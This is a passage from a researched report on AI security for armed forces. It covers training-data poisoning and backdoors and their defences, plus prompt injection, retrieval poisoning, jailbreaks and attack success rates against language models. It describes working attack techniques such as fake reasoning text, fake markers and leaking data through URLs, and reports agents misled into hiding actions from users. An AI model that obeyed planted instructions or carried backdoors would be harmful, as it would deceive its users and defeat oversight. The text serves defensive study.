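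A careful attacker makes poisoned examples that don't look unusual. Fendley and colleagues use the term input stealthiness for how well such examples escape detection by a program or a human reviewer. Early triggers for language models were odd strings such as "cf", which a search for rare words could find. Newer triggers can be a type of sentence structure, so no single word is out of place. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples also have correct labels, so a reviewer can't find them by looking for labeling errors.

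Stricter filters produce more false alarms. The largest model in the 250-document study was trained on the equivalent of about 155 million documents the length of the poisoned ones. If a filter wrongly flags one clean document in 1,000, reviewers would have to read about 155,000 clean documents to find the 250 poisoned ones. The developer of a general language model can avoid this review by discarding everything the filter flags, since the web has plenty of other text.

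An army often can't safely discard outliers, because they may include the first pictures of a new enemy missile launcher, which its classifier most needs. The fruit sorter from the previous section has the same problem. A rule that discards any combination with ten or fewer photographs would remove the five poisoned photographs of stickered apples, but also all ten genuine photographs of russet pears. An attacker who knew the rule could evade it by adding eleven photographs of stickered apples instead of five.

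The agencies also recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. They wrote this in May 2025, five months before the study by Souly and colleagues gave reason to doubt that adding clean data works against backdoors.

### Training with a guarantee

Filtering can fail without anyone noticing. Some training methods come with a proof that a certain number of poisoned examples could not have changed a particular answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed one for neural networks, based on partition and voting. With 100 models it works like this:

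1. The developer fixes a rule that assigns each training example to one of 100 shares. Levine and Feizi added up a picture's pixel values, divided the total by the number of shares and used the remainder.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each share, always in the same way, so that the same share produces the same model every time.
3. When a new picture arrives, all 100 models label it and the most common label wins.

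An inserted example goes into only one share of the training data, so it can change only one model's vote. This holds only if the rule that assigns examples to shares depends on nothing but the example itself. Assigning examples in turn would not work, because one inserted near the start would move every later example to a different share.

Suppose 70 models label a vehicle "truck", 20 label it "launcher" and the other ten choose other labels. At worst, each inserted example turns a vote for "truck" into a vote for "launcher", which narrows the gap of 50 by two. After 24 insertions the vote is 46 to 44 and "truck" still wins. A 25th makes it 45 to 45, so it can at most force a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of labels. If the leading label has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result is safe against r insertions or deletions, where

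r = (a − b − t) / 2, rounded down

and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if the leader would. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it deletes one version and inserts another, possibly in a different share. The same 70–20 vote is therefore safe against 12 altered examples.

The guarantee also applies to training data that may already contain poison. If models trained on that data vote 70 to 20, removing up to 24 inserted examples would not have changed the winner. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that this covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. But the proof shows only that poison did not change the answer, which may still be wrong, for example if 70 models mistake a launcher for a truck because of poor light.

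The protection varies widely by dataset. Levine and Feizi guaranteed the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on a standard set of handwritten digits. The figure was 20 on German traffic signs and only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images.

The method lowers accuracy because each model learns from a small part of the data. If an army has 500 pictures of a rare launcher, each of 100 models gets about five. Levine and Feizi also tested a version for attacks that change only labels, in which every model can learn from all the pictures but gets only its own share of the labels. This version was just over 93 per cent accurate on the digits, compared with more than 99 per cent for ordinary networks. Training 100 models, each on a hundredth of the data, need not take much more computing than training one model on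 all of it. But in use, every picture has to go through all 100 models, which may be too much for a drone's computer.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by giving each example to several models in a planned pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can withstand a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n. If that is true, partition-and-vote with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so there may be little room for further improvement. Partition-and-vote also makes extra clean data useful again, because doubling the data allows twice as many shares of the same size, while each poisoned example still reaches only one of them.

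Large language models are a much worse fit. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 inserted documents would take 501 models, even if their vote were unanimous. Splitting the largest dataset in the 250-document study 501 ways would leave each model about 520 million tokens. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion in the original. Voting is also difficult when the output is free text, since two correct summaries may not share a sentence. The method is more realistic for a narrow classifier, or for fine-tuning a model to choose from a fixed list of labels.

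### Scanning a finished model

An armed force that downloads a finished model has no control over its training data. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, therefore started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to see whether inspectors could find a backdoor by examining only the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches.

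The first, trigger inversion, reconstructs the trigger by working backwards from a wrong answer. An inspector picks a label, such as "truck", and collects clean pictures of other things. A program then searches for the smallest patch that makes the model label nearly all of them "truck". In a simple version, it chooses the patch δ to minimise

Σ loss(f(xᵢ + δ; w), truck) + λ · size(δ)

Here f(xᵢ + δ; w) is the model's output for picture i with the patch added, and λ sets the penalty for a large patch. The program adjusts the patch much as training adjusts weights, but the weights w stay fixed. The inspector repeats the search for every label. Normally it takes a large change to make the model label a launcher as a truck. If a small white square is enough, and no other label can be produced by such a small change, the square may well be a trigger.

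In the second approach, weight analysis, inspectors gather models they know to be clean and others with planted backdoors, then train a program to tell the two groups apart from statistics of their weights. This is fast and requires no pictures, and it worked best on small models for which such a collection existed. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint. Trigger inversion needed far more computing but was arguably the most successful method in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew.

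Inspectors can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it produces internally while processing an input. For example, they can record activations for inputs with and without a trigger and fit a linear probe, a simple rule that separates the two. The TrojAI teams studied linear probes and also looked for anomalies in how strongly different parts of an input affected the output. A probe usually needs examples of triggered inputs, so it is less useful against an unknown trigger.

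Scanners can also flag models that nobody has tampered with. TrojAI's researchers found that models often learn short cuts by accident, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker could exploit these "natural" trojans just like planted ones. Finding one reveals a real weakness, but isn't evidence of sabotage. False alarms can also easily outnumber real detections. Suppose, using invented rates, that 10 of 1,000 downloaded models have backdoors, and that a scanner detects 90 per cent of those but also flags 10 per cent of the clean models. It would raise 108 alarms, of which only nine would be real.

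Scanning is weakest for language models, the kind of model the Pentagon has given to its whole workforce. Pixels in an image can change by tiny amounts, which lets the search improve a patch gradually, but a word can only be swapped for another word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible triggers five tokens long. The inspector also doesn't know what behaviour to look for, because a language model has no short list of labels to try. Reese and colleagues judged traditional detection methods obsolete for these models and called the situation a "security crisis". Techniques that worked on images needed considerable rework before they could handle text.

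Engineers may find a backdoor without being able to remove it fully. A defender who reconstructs the trigger could write corrective examples like those that weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. But TrojAI's researchers concluded that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem, since some of the vulnerability may persist. For a targeting model, it is therefore safer to discard the weights and retrain from data with a sound record, if such data exists.

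### Records and tests for outside models

Often the user can't scan a model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that defences applied after training need full access to the weights and a small set of clean data, which has to be as well protected as an independent test set. A customer who can only send prompts to a developer's service has to rely on the developer's records instead.

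The NSA and its partners advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a model and its training data are free from known compromised data. This is a weak assurance because it covers only known problems, and a backdoor succeeds when the developer misses it. The agencies call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and would like developers to supply test results showing how well their filters work.

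A more useful record would list the base model, the data and adapters added at each stage, and a signed hash of the final weights. A buyer could use it to confirm that nobody had swapped the file in transit. If someone later discovered that a public dataset had been poisoned, the buyer could also look up which fielded models were trained on it. The record would not reveal a backdoor that the publisher built in before signing the model. For that reason, Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions, in Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, recommends rigorously scanning and testing outside models before use. He also warns that without clear rules for acquiring, updating and retiring models, "one-off experiments" can become long-term risks.

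DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has paid for some of the testing tools. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) brought together researchers from IBM, Google, MITRE and elsewhere. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, they improved IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public library of tools and techniques, and released data that developers can use to practise attacking and defending their own systems. Some of this material covers patches that fool a model in use rather than poisoned training data. The tests also show only how a model responds to known attacks. DARPA's later SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a red team, a group authorised to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems to find their weaknesses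 first.

### Sharing data without sharing control of it

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy orders the department's components to share data widely, which seems to conflict with keeping the data under control. Some kinds of sharing, but not all, raise the risk of data poisoning because they let more people change what a model learns from.

| Form of sharing | Who gains the ability to alter training data | Effect on poisoning risk |
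|---|---|---|
| Reading one master copy | Nobody | Little direct effect |
| Adding data to a common training set | Every contributor | Rises with each contributor |
| Editing the master copy | Every editor, including over other units' data | Rises most |
| Passing on a trained model | Nobody new | Spreads any existing backdoor |
| Exchanging hashes and warnings about bad sources | Nobody | Falls |

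Suppose each contributor to the training data independently has a 1 per cent chance of being an enemy's agent or having a stolen account. The chance that at least one is compromised is about 5 per cent with five contributors and 63 per cent with 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Adding 1,000 people who can only read the data doesn't change that figure, but a reader may leak the data, and an enemy who has seen it can design poisoned examples that blend in with it.

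Read access also carries risks, mainly to secrecy. Wilcom's article for Federal News Network describes a system that retrieves a document above an analyst's clearance and summarises it in an answer, so the analyst learns its contents without opening it. Wilcom would tag every document, and every fragment the software can retrieve, with its classification and access rights. He prefers this to separate stores for each level of secrecy, which duplicate data. Keeping fewer copies also leaves fewer places where an intruder could alter a record, but it makes controlling who can edit the remaining copy much more important.

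Partition-and-vote could make even pooled data safer. If every contributor signed their data, the developer could put each contributor's examples in a separate share. A compromised contributor would then control one vote out of 100, however many bad examples they inserted. Levine and Feizi did not test this arrangement, and it would work badly if one unit had only desert pictures and another had only snow pictures.

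All these controls take time and money, and Swanson has argued for using the fewest that reduce the risk to a reasonable level. In 2024, Swanson described the Army's AI Layered Defense Framework, which sorts AI tools into three layers. Tools that could do little harm if compromised get basic protection, while models whose compromise the Army could not accept get the strongest available. However, data can move between layers. If engineers reuse pictures from a low-risk logistics experiment to train a targeting model, those pictures need the checks that the targeting model requires. Some of those checks may no longer be possible without a record of who collected and labelled the pictures.

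## Attacks on language models in use

An attacker can manipulate a language model in use through the text it reads, even if the model is sound and its training data is clean. A few sentences in the right document may be enough, and the attacker doesn't need to alter the model's weights.

Suppose a brigade captures 300 documents in an abandoned headquarters and has an AI assistant summarise them for an analyst. Before leaving, the enemy added small print to one of them, a fuel ledger, telling any AI assistant to leave out a river crossing that the ledger mentions. A person reading the ledger would easily spot the trick, but the assistant might follow the instruction.

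### One stream of text

The assistant's input consists of the developer's standing instructions, the analyst's request and the documents. Software joins them into a single sequence of tokens, x₁ to xₜ, and the model calculates a probability for every possible next token:

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the summary is finished. The expression does not include who wrote each token. The analyst's request for a summary and the enemy's request to omit the crossing are both made up of earlier tokens, which make some continuations more likely than others.

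Developers try to keep the parts of a model's input separate by putting special markers between them and training the model on examples in which it follows the user and ignores orders inside documents. This makes an enemy's planted orders less likely to work. But the model has only learned a tendency, which no software enforces as a rule, so unfamiliar wording can get past it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public contest in which people tried to hijack agents. The most successful strategy was planting text that looked like the model's own reasoning. Fake versions of the markers also worked comparatively well against OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

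Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types instructions into the system, and indirect when the attacker puts them in something the model will read later, such as the ledger. Indirect injection is the greater worry for an army because the attacker doesn't need an account on the system or even a computer.

### Writing, searching and acting

If the assistant can only write text, the worst the enemy's paragraph can do is make the summary wrong. Anyone who reads the original ledger will still find the crossing. But the brigade uses an assistant so that the analyst doesn't have to read 300 originals, and planners who have never heard of the crossing may leave the road to it unguarded. The same method could make the assistant report a clinic as a depot.

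If the assistant can search, the hostile paragraph could make it look up the brigade's own plans and add them to the summary, which might then go to people who aren't cleared to see them. Even an assistant that can only read web pages can leak secrets, because it can put them in the address of a page it requests, and the owner of the server can read that address. Every page it opens may also contain more hostile text.

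If the assistant can take actions as well as write summaries, the enemy's text could make it file the ledger as worthless or cancel a drone flight over the river. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes the worst case as whatever would happen if the attacker had direct access to the same tools.

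The analyst may see no sign of such an attack. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, most attacks counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and left no hint of it in its final answer. In one scenario, a marketing email made an assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its report on urgent mail. The assistant's action log would show the change, but such logs are long and few users read them.

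### Poisoned document collections

The brigade will probably keep its captured documents in a searchable collection. The ledger could then affect the answers given months later to people who don't know where it came from. Retrieval poisoning means planting text in a collection so that a model will retrieve it and give a distorted answer.

Retrieval software commonly turns the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, q and d, and scores how alike they are:

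similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The score is close to 1 when two texts are about the same thing. The model receives only the passages with the highest scores, perhaps the top five. An attacker's passage only has to reach the top five for one question, which it can do by repeating words an analyst is likely to use. A million documents on other subjects don't prevent this, because their scores are too low. Only good documents about the same river crossing could displace the false one, so obscure subjects are the easiest to poison.

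A planted passage can mislead the assistant with only a false statement, such as that a bridge collapsed last spring, and a filter that looks for commands would let it through. Deleting the passage ends its effect, unless the same document collection also contains saved summaries in which the assistant earlier repeated the statement.

Pentagon and intelligence officials have promoted retrieval as a way to reduce made-up answers. In 2024 Breaking Defense quoted John Beieler, a science and technology official in the office of the US Director of National Intelligence, on "grounding" models in intelligence reports and "things that exist". This helps, but anyone who can add a report could then use it to corrupt the model's answers.

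### Propaganda written for chatbots

Anyone can add pages to the open web, which chatbots with a search tool use all the time. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites in dozens of languages, publishes millions of articles a year but has few visitors. Some researchers therefore suspect that it publishes mainly for chatbots and the companies that collect text to train them.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. About a third of the answers repeated the claim. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported a much smaller effect that August in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their test of four chatbots, 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent cited Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claim was doubtful. They concluded that chatbots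 cite the network mainly when reliable sites have written little on a subject, and found little evidence that it had manipulated the models more generally.

Some of the gap comes from the wording of the questions. NewsGuard asked the chatbots about each claim neutrally, then in a way that assumed it was true, and then as someone who wanted to spread it would. Few ordinary users ask the third kind of question, so one-third is probably too high an estimate for everyday use. But the explanation from Alyukov's team should worry an intelligence analyst, because reliable sites have written little about subjects like a skirmish in a small village.

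### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak gets a model to drop its own limits. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the developer, from prompt injection, in which an outsider works against the user.

Jailbreaks are possible for much the same reason as injections. Developers train a model to refuse by using examples of forbidden requests, and a user can look for a way to word a request so that it doesn't resemble them, for instance by presenting it as fiction. The limits on the best-known models still fail. Dille (2026) reported in November that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, had developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (*Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*).

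Individual jailbreak claims are harder to judge. According to SecurityWeek, after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A count of jailbreaks therefore depends on how harmful an answer must be to qualify as one.

An army could face a more mundane version of this problem. Suppose a brigade's assistant has standing instructions never to recommend targets. If those instructions are only text at the top of the input, an impatient officer with no bad intentions could write prompts that get the assistant to recommend targets anyway.

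Resistance to injection doesn't guarantee resistance to jailbreaks or other misuse. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the model roughly matched or beat its predecessor, Opus 5, on every injection test reported. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

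### Leaks

Sensitive data can also leak without an attack. Many public chatbots collect what users type and use it to train later models. "You're not simply taking data one-way," Winston Beauchamp, then a deputy chief information officer for the US Air Force department, warned in the 2024 Breaking Defense article. A military user's question may be worth stealing because it can contain paragraphs of context about an operation.

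Buyers of AI products can't always tell where their questions go. Stephen Wallace, chief technology officer of the agency that runs much of the Pentagon's network, described products whose interface ran in an approved government cloud but sent questions to a commercial model outside it. Wallace said the Pentagon doesn't allow this, but officials had seen it "many times".

Fine-tuning a model on secrets is also risky, because someone who obtains the weights may be able to recover some of what the model learned. Wallace worried that such a model might "walk right out the door". Retrieval keeps the secrets in a searchable collection instead of the weights, but users may still be able to get at them. Chen and colleagues describe attacks that extract private documents with carefully written questions, and others that recover information from the lists of numbers used for searching. An army therefore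 has to protect those lists as carefully as the documents they came from. Users can also extract a developer's hidden instructions, from which an enemy may learn what the assistant has orders to ignore.

### How often attacks succeed

The security firm Gray Swan ran the contest with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Opus 4.5 still succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

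Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. An enemy writing in a fuel ledger would have to guess both, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn. But a military intelligence service could spend far more than the $40,000 prize pool, so it might exceed those rates despite knowing less.

Those models are now about a year old. Gray Swan has held further rounds, and the latest one listed in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) was in August. It has also turned attacks from the first half of 2026 into a fixed test. Anthropic reported the results in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a model superseded in November by Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). With 15 attempts, attackers broke Fable 5.1 in 1.0 per cent of cases. The best model from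 another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed in 9.2 per cent, and most of the others failed in 24 to 53 per cent.

GenAI.mil offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok but not Claude, so the Pentagon's staff don't have the model with the best result. The comparison isn't quite even, because Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Those companies also publish less. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave only one figure for prompt injection, based on attacks OpenAI already knew. The model scored 0.963 for robustness, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, failures rose from 0.2 to 3.7 per cent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported few failures when attackers addressed GPT-5.6 directly and more when attacks came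 through tools and outside content. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6 Astra, as "significantly more robust".

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a 4.7 per cent success rate for a single strong attack on that model. The formula predicts 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6 and 63 per cent. Attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If a third of the scenarios never broke, the success rate could not rise above two-thirds, however many attempts were made.

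The table also includes figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat took from the model's February 2026 system card, and more of Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1. "Probes" are programs that inspect incoming text for injected instructions, and "auto mode" adds a check on outgoing actions.

| Model and task | Attempts per scenario | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
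| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% (57.1% at 200 with safeguards) |
| Fable 5.1, fixed attacks on mixed tasks | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.1% / 0.7% / 1.0% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, trained attacker | 200 | 56.9% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios |
| The same, with probes | 200 | 12.8% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, operating a screen, trained attacker | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
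| Fable 5.1, web browser | 10 | 2.6% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios |
| The same, with auto mode | 10 | None in 110 scenarios |

### Attackers who adapt

Fable 5.1 withstood 99 per cent of attackers in one row of the table and failed in 38 of 40 scenarios in another. The two tests differed in their tasks, number of attempts and attacker. The first used a fixed list of attacks, while the second used Shade, a Gray Swan program that had trained on the same 40 scenarios and learned from its failures. Anthropic considers the second test more generous to the attacker than real conditions would be.

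Nasr and colleagues showed how much this difference matters by testing 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections, most of which had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. In their attacks, a program or a person repeatedly proposed candidate texts, tried them, scored how close each came to succeeding and used the best to write the next batch. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

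One of them, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted document so that the request comes last in the input. When this defence and a similar one that marks out trusted text were tested against a standard list of attacks, success rates were as low as 1 per cent. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. A typical successful attack presented the attacker's task as something the assistant had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this kind of attack, and may give the assistant another reason to complete the supposed first step.

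The designers of a defence can study the attacks in a fixed test in advance. Passing the test shows that those attacks no longer work, but a real attacker will look for others. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 include a coding test in which none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. Seven months later, a better-trained attacker broke newer Claude models in nearly every coding scenario it tried. The scenarios may have differed, but an attack success rate of zero can evidently depend as much on the attacker as on the model.

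Anthropic's coding results also show one safeguard weakening another. When a filter flags a request as possible hacking, it passes the request from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The stronger attacker succeeded only through the older model, and never in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

In wartime, an enemy that never sees how the brigade's assistant responds can still adapt its attacks by buying access to the commercial version of the same model and practising on that. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their contest on other models. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks taken from one of the weakest models worked on Opus 4.5. An enemy who doesn't know which model the brigade uses would therefore do well to practise on the most robust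 one available. Military versions may have different instructions and filters, which would stop some of these attacks.

### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, unlike SQL injection, an older attack that engineers learned to stop. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into an ordinary web form, and a badly written site runs it. Engineers prevent this by sending the database a command with a blank in it and sending the user's text separately. The database then treats whatever fills the blank as data, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no separate place for data, since there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers use training and markers to add a distinction between instructions and data, but the underlying technology doesn't have one.

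David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone without authority can trick into using its own authority for them. Blocking known phrases is a poor defence because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. Designers should assume that some attacks will succeed, limit what the system can then do, and consider not using a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk. David C likes the rule of thumb that a model should have no more privileges than the author of the text it is reading. By that rule, the brigade's assistant should have no more privileges than the enemy, who wrote the text it reads.

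One reply is that engineers can separate instructions from data outside the model. David C cites early work on this by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. In these designs, one model sees only the analyst's request and writes a plan, another with no tools reads the documents, and ordinary software carries out the plan. The brigade's plan would be to summarise 300 documents and show the result to the analyst. Text in the ledger couldn't add a step that cancels a flight. But the model that reads the ledger still takes in a single stream of text, so the summary could still omit the crossing. The design protects the system's actions better than it protects what people believe, and an army also acts on those beliefs.

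Another reply is that attacks are succeeding less often, and a model that resists nearly every attack may be safe enough even if nobody can prove it safe. Two successes in 2,800 attempts on screen-based tasks is a very good result. However, Gray Swan normally trains Shade against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on the new one, so an attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 itself might do better. Even a low success rate also matters when an attacker can make many attempts. If an enemy leaves behind 1,000 altered documents, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). David C's case therefore looks stronger for assistants that read enemy material in bulk than for those that read only an army's own regulations.

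### What an isolated network blocks

Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that the Pentagon preferred to run models on its own isolated networks. Isolation works best against attacks that need an outside connection.

| Attack | Effect of isolation |
|---|---|
| A vendor collects users' questions | Blocked |
| An injected instruction sends data to an outside server | Blocked |
| The assistant opens a hostile web page | Blocked, unless someone imports a copy |
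| An outsider tries many attacks and watches the replies | Blocked, but the enemy can practise on a public version |
| Hostile text in captured or intercepted material | Not blocked |
| A false passage in the document collection | Not blocked once someone has imported it |
| An authorised user jailbreaks the model | Not blocked |
| Secrets reach a user on the same network who isn't cleared for them | Not blocked |
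| A backdoor or propaganda already in the weights | Not blocked |

The fuel ledger gets onto the secret network because the brigade itself puts it there. Intelligence work consists largely of bringing enemy text onto such networks, and no barrier between networks can keep out text that analysts want to read. Isolation would stop the assistant from sending the brigade's plans to the enemy, but it would not stop the assistant from leaving the crossing out of the summary or cancelling a drone flight, since it can do both from inside the network.

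Isolated copies may also become outdated. Developers can update a public service at any time, but someone has to approve a new model and install it on a secret network. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Participants had developed some of those attacks on the older model, so the comparison overstates the newer model's advantage, but an army's model would probably still have been easier to fool if it was one version behind.

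## What testing before fielding can show

Tests provide much of the evidence for deciding whether a newer model is good enough for its job before it replaces an old one on a secret network. In developmental testing, contractors and the government look for faults in a design and check it against its specifications. In operational testing, the government has typical users try the system under realistic conditions to learn whether it works in its mission. According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Pentagon has traditionally held its first full operational tests on units from an early, small production run. This timing suits a vehicle, whose design then stays much the same for years, better than a model that its developer may replace within months.

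The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the rules for operational testing of AI. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on developmental testing, which comes earlier.

### Four datasets

Suppose a contractor is building a classifier to find missile launchers in drone pictures. Under the manual, the project needs four sets of labelled pictures.

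| Dataset | Who has it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Setting the model's weights |
| Validation | Developer | Checking progress and adjusting settings during training |
| Test | Developer and government testers | Measuring the finished model |
| Independent test | Government testers only | Measuring the model on pictures its developer has never seen |

The developer tunes the classifier to do well on the training and validation pictures, so good scores on those are weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Scores on the ordinary test set can also be too high. If the developer builds 20 versions of the classifier, each right 90 per cent of the time with unrelated errors, and tries them all on the same 500 test pictures, the best version will score about 92.5 per cent by luck alone, but its accuracy in use will still be 90 per cent.

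The independent test set avoids this problem because the developer can't use it to pick a version. The manual bars any overlap between this set and the other three. The pictures should resemble real operations and include some faulty inputs and unfamiliar conditions. Testers are supposed to keep adding to them.

The ban on overlap does not rule out near-copies. Two frames taken a second apart in the same drone video are different pictures but look almost identical. If one is in the training set and the other in the independent set, the model may get the second right only because it learned the first. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that a test set too similar to the training data shows little about how the model will perform in new conditions, while one that is too different can make a model fail without teaching the testers much. Researchers are still studying how to measure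 this similarity. Splitting the data by flight or location, instead of by picture, would at least remove the near-copies.

### The model, the system and the users

Testers can first examine the model alone. Engineers can test an aircraft at a few speeds and altitudes and estimate its performance in between. Performance usually changes smoothly, and they know from physics where it won't, such as near the speed of sound. No theory predicts where a classifier will fail. It might recognise a launcher at noon and at two o'clock but miss it at one because of a shadow. According to the guidebook, standard test designs therefore tend to make such models look more predictable than they are, and testers should measure average and worst-case performance separately. Training also involves chance, so a contractor who retrains a model on the same data may get one with different weak spots.

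Next, the testers put the model into the system. A drone's small computer may need a compressed version of the classifier, which can give different answers from the original. A mapping program may then drop the confidence scores, so a doubtful label looks the same as a certain one. The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to check how the parts interact and what an error could cause.

Finally, users try the system in realistic conditions. Testers measure workload and response time, and check whether users can predict what the system will do and react when it does something unexpected. The guidebook advises against using engineers, contractors or "golden" crews for these tests, since they might notice errors that an ordinary unit would miss.

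The manual also requires tests against deliberate interference, including data poisoning and inputs designed to fool the model. These tests are much easier with access to the training data and weights, so testers are supposed to help write that access into contracts. They don't always get it, and the guidebook describes cases in which the government can't even send inputs to the model separately from the rest of the system. Testers then have to look for the model's faults in the behaviour of the whole system, and may not be able to tell which part caused a failure.

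### What the manual leaves out

The manual excludes generative AI, which includes every language model on GenAI.mil, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The guidebook's examples of reinforcement learning include electronic warfare and automated defensive weapons, so the exclusion affects more than office software. The Pentagon said it would update the manual when test procedures for these kinds of AI matured.

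It had not done so by the summer of 2026. The Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, had entries up to 10 July and still showed the December 2024 version with no changes. In April, the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, listed no AI testing guidebook newer than the one from February 2025. That guidebook describes generative AI testing as "still in its infancy" and leaves most of the subject to a future edition. The manual tells test planners to allow for hallucinations, although the systems best known for them are outside its scope.

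The manual doesn't cover language models. Testers can still test them, but they have no prescribed procedure to follow, and commanders have no common standard to ask for. In Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The team was due by June 2026, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2027 as the deadline for the framework, including testing procedures. Pentagon staff will have been using GenAI.mil for 18 months by then. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* gives 2028 as the deadline for assessing major systems.

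Even where the existing rules apply, they fit fast-changing software poorly. GAO found that test policies for the two acquisition routes accounting for most weapons spending largely lacked good practices such as repeated rounds of testing with user feedback. The Pentagon has since ordered changes to its test rules, but it has also been cutting its operational test office.

### How many trials a rare failure takes

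Suppose the classifier labels n pictures without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set the 95 per cent upper bound at the failure rate that would produce a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n
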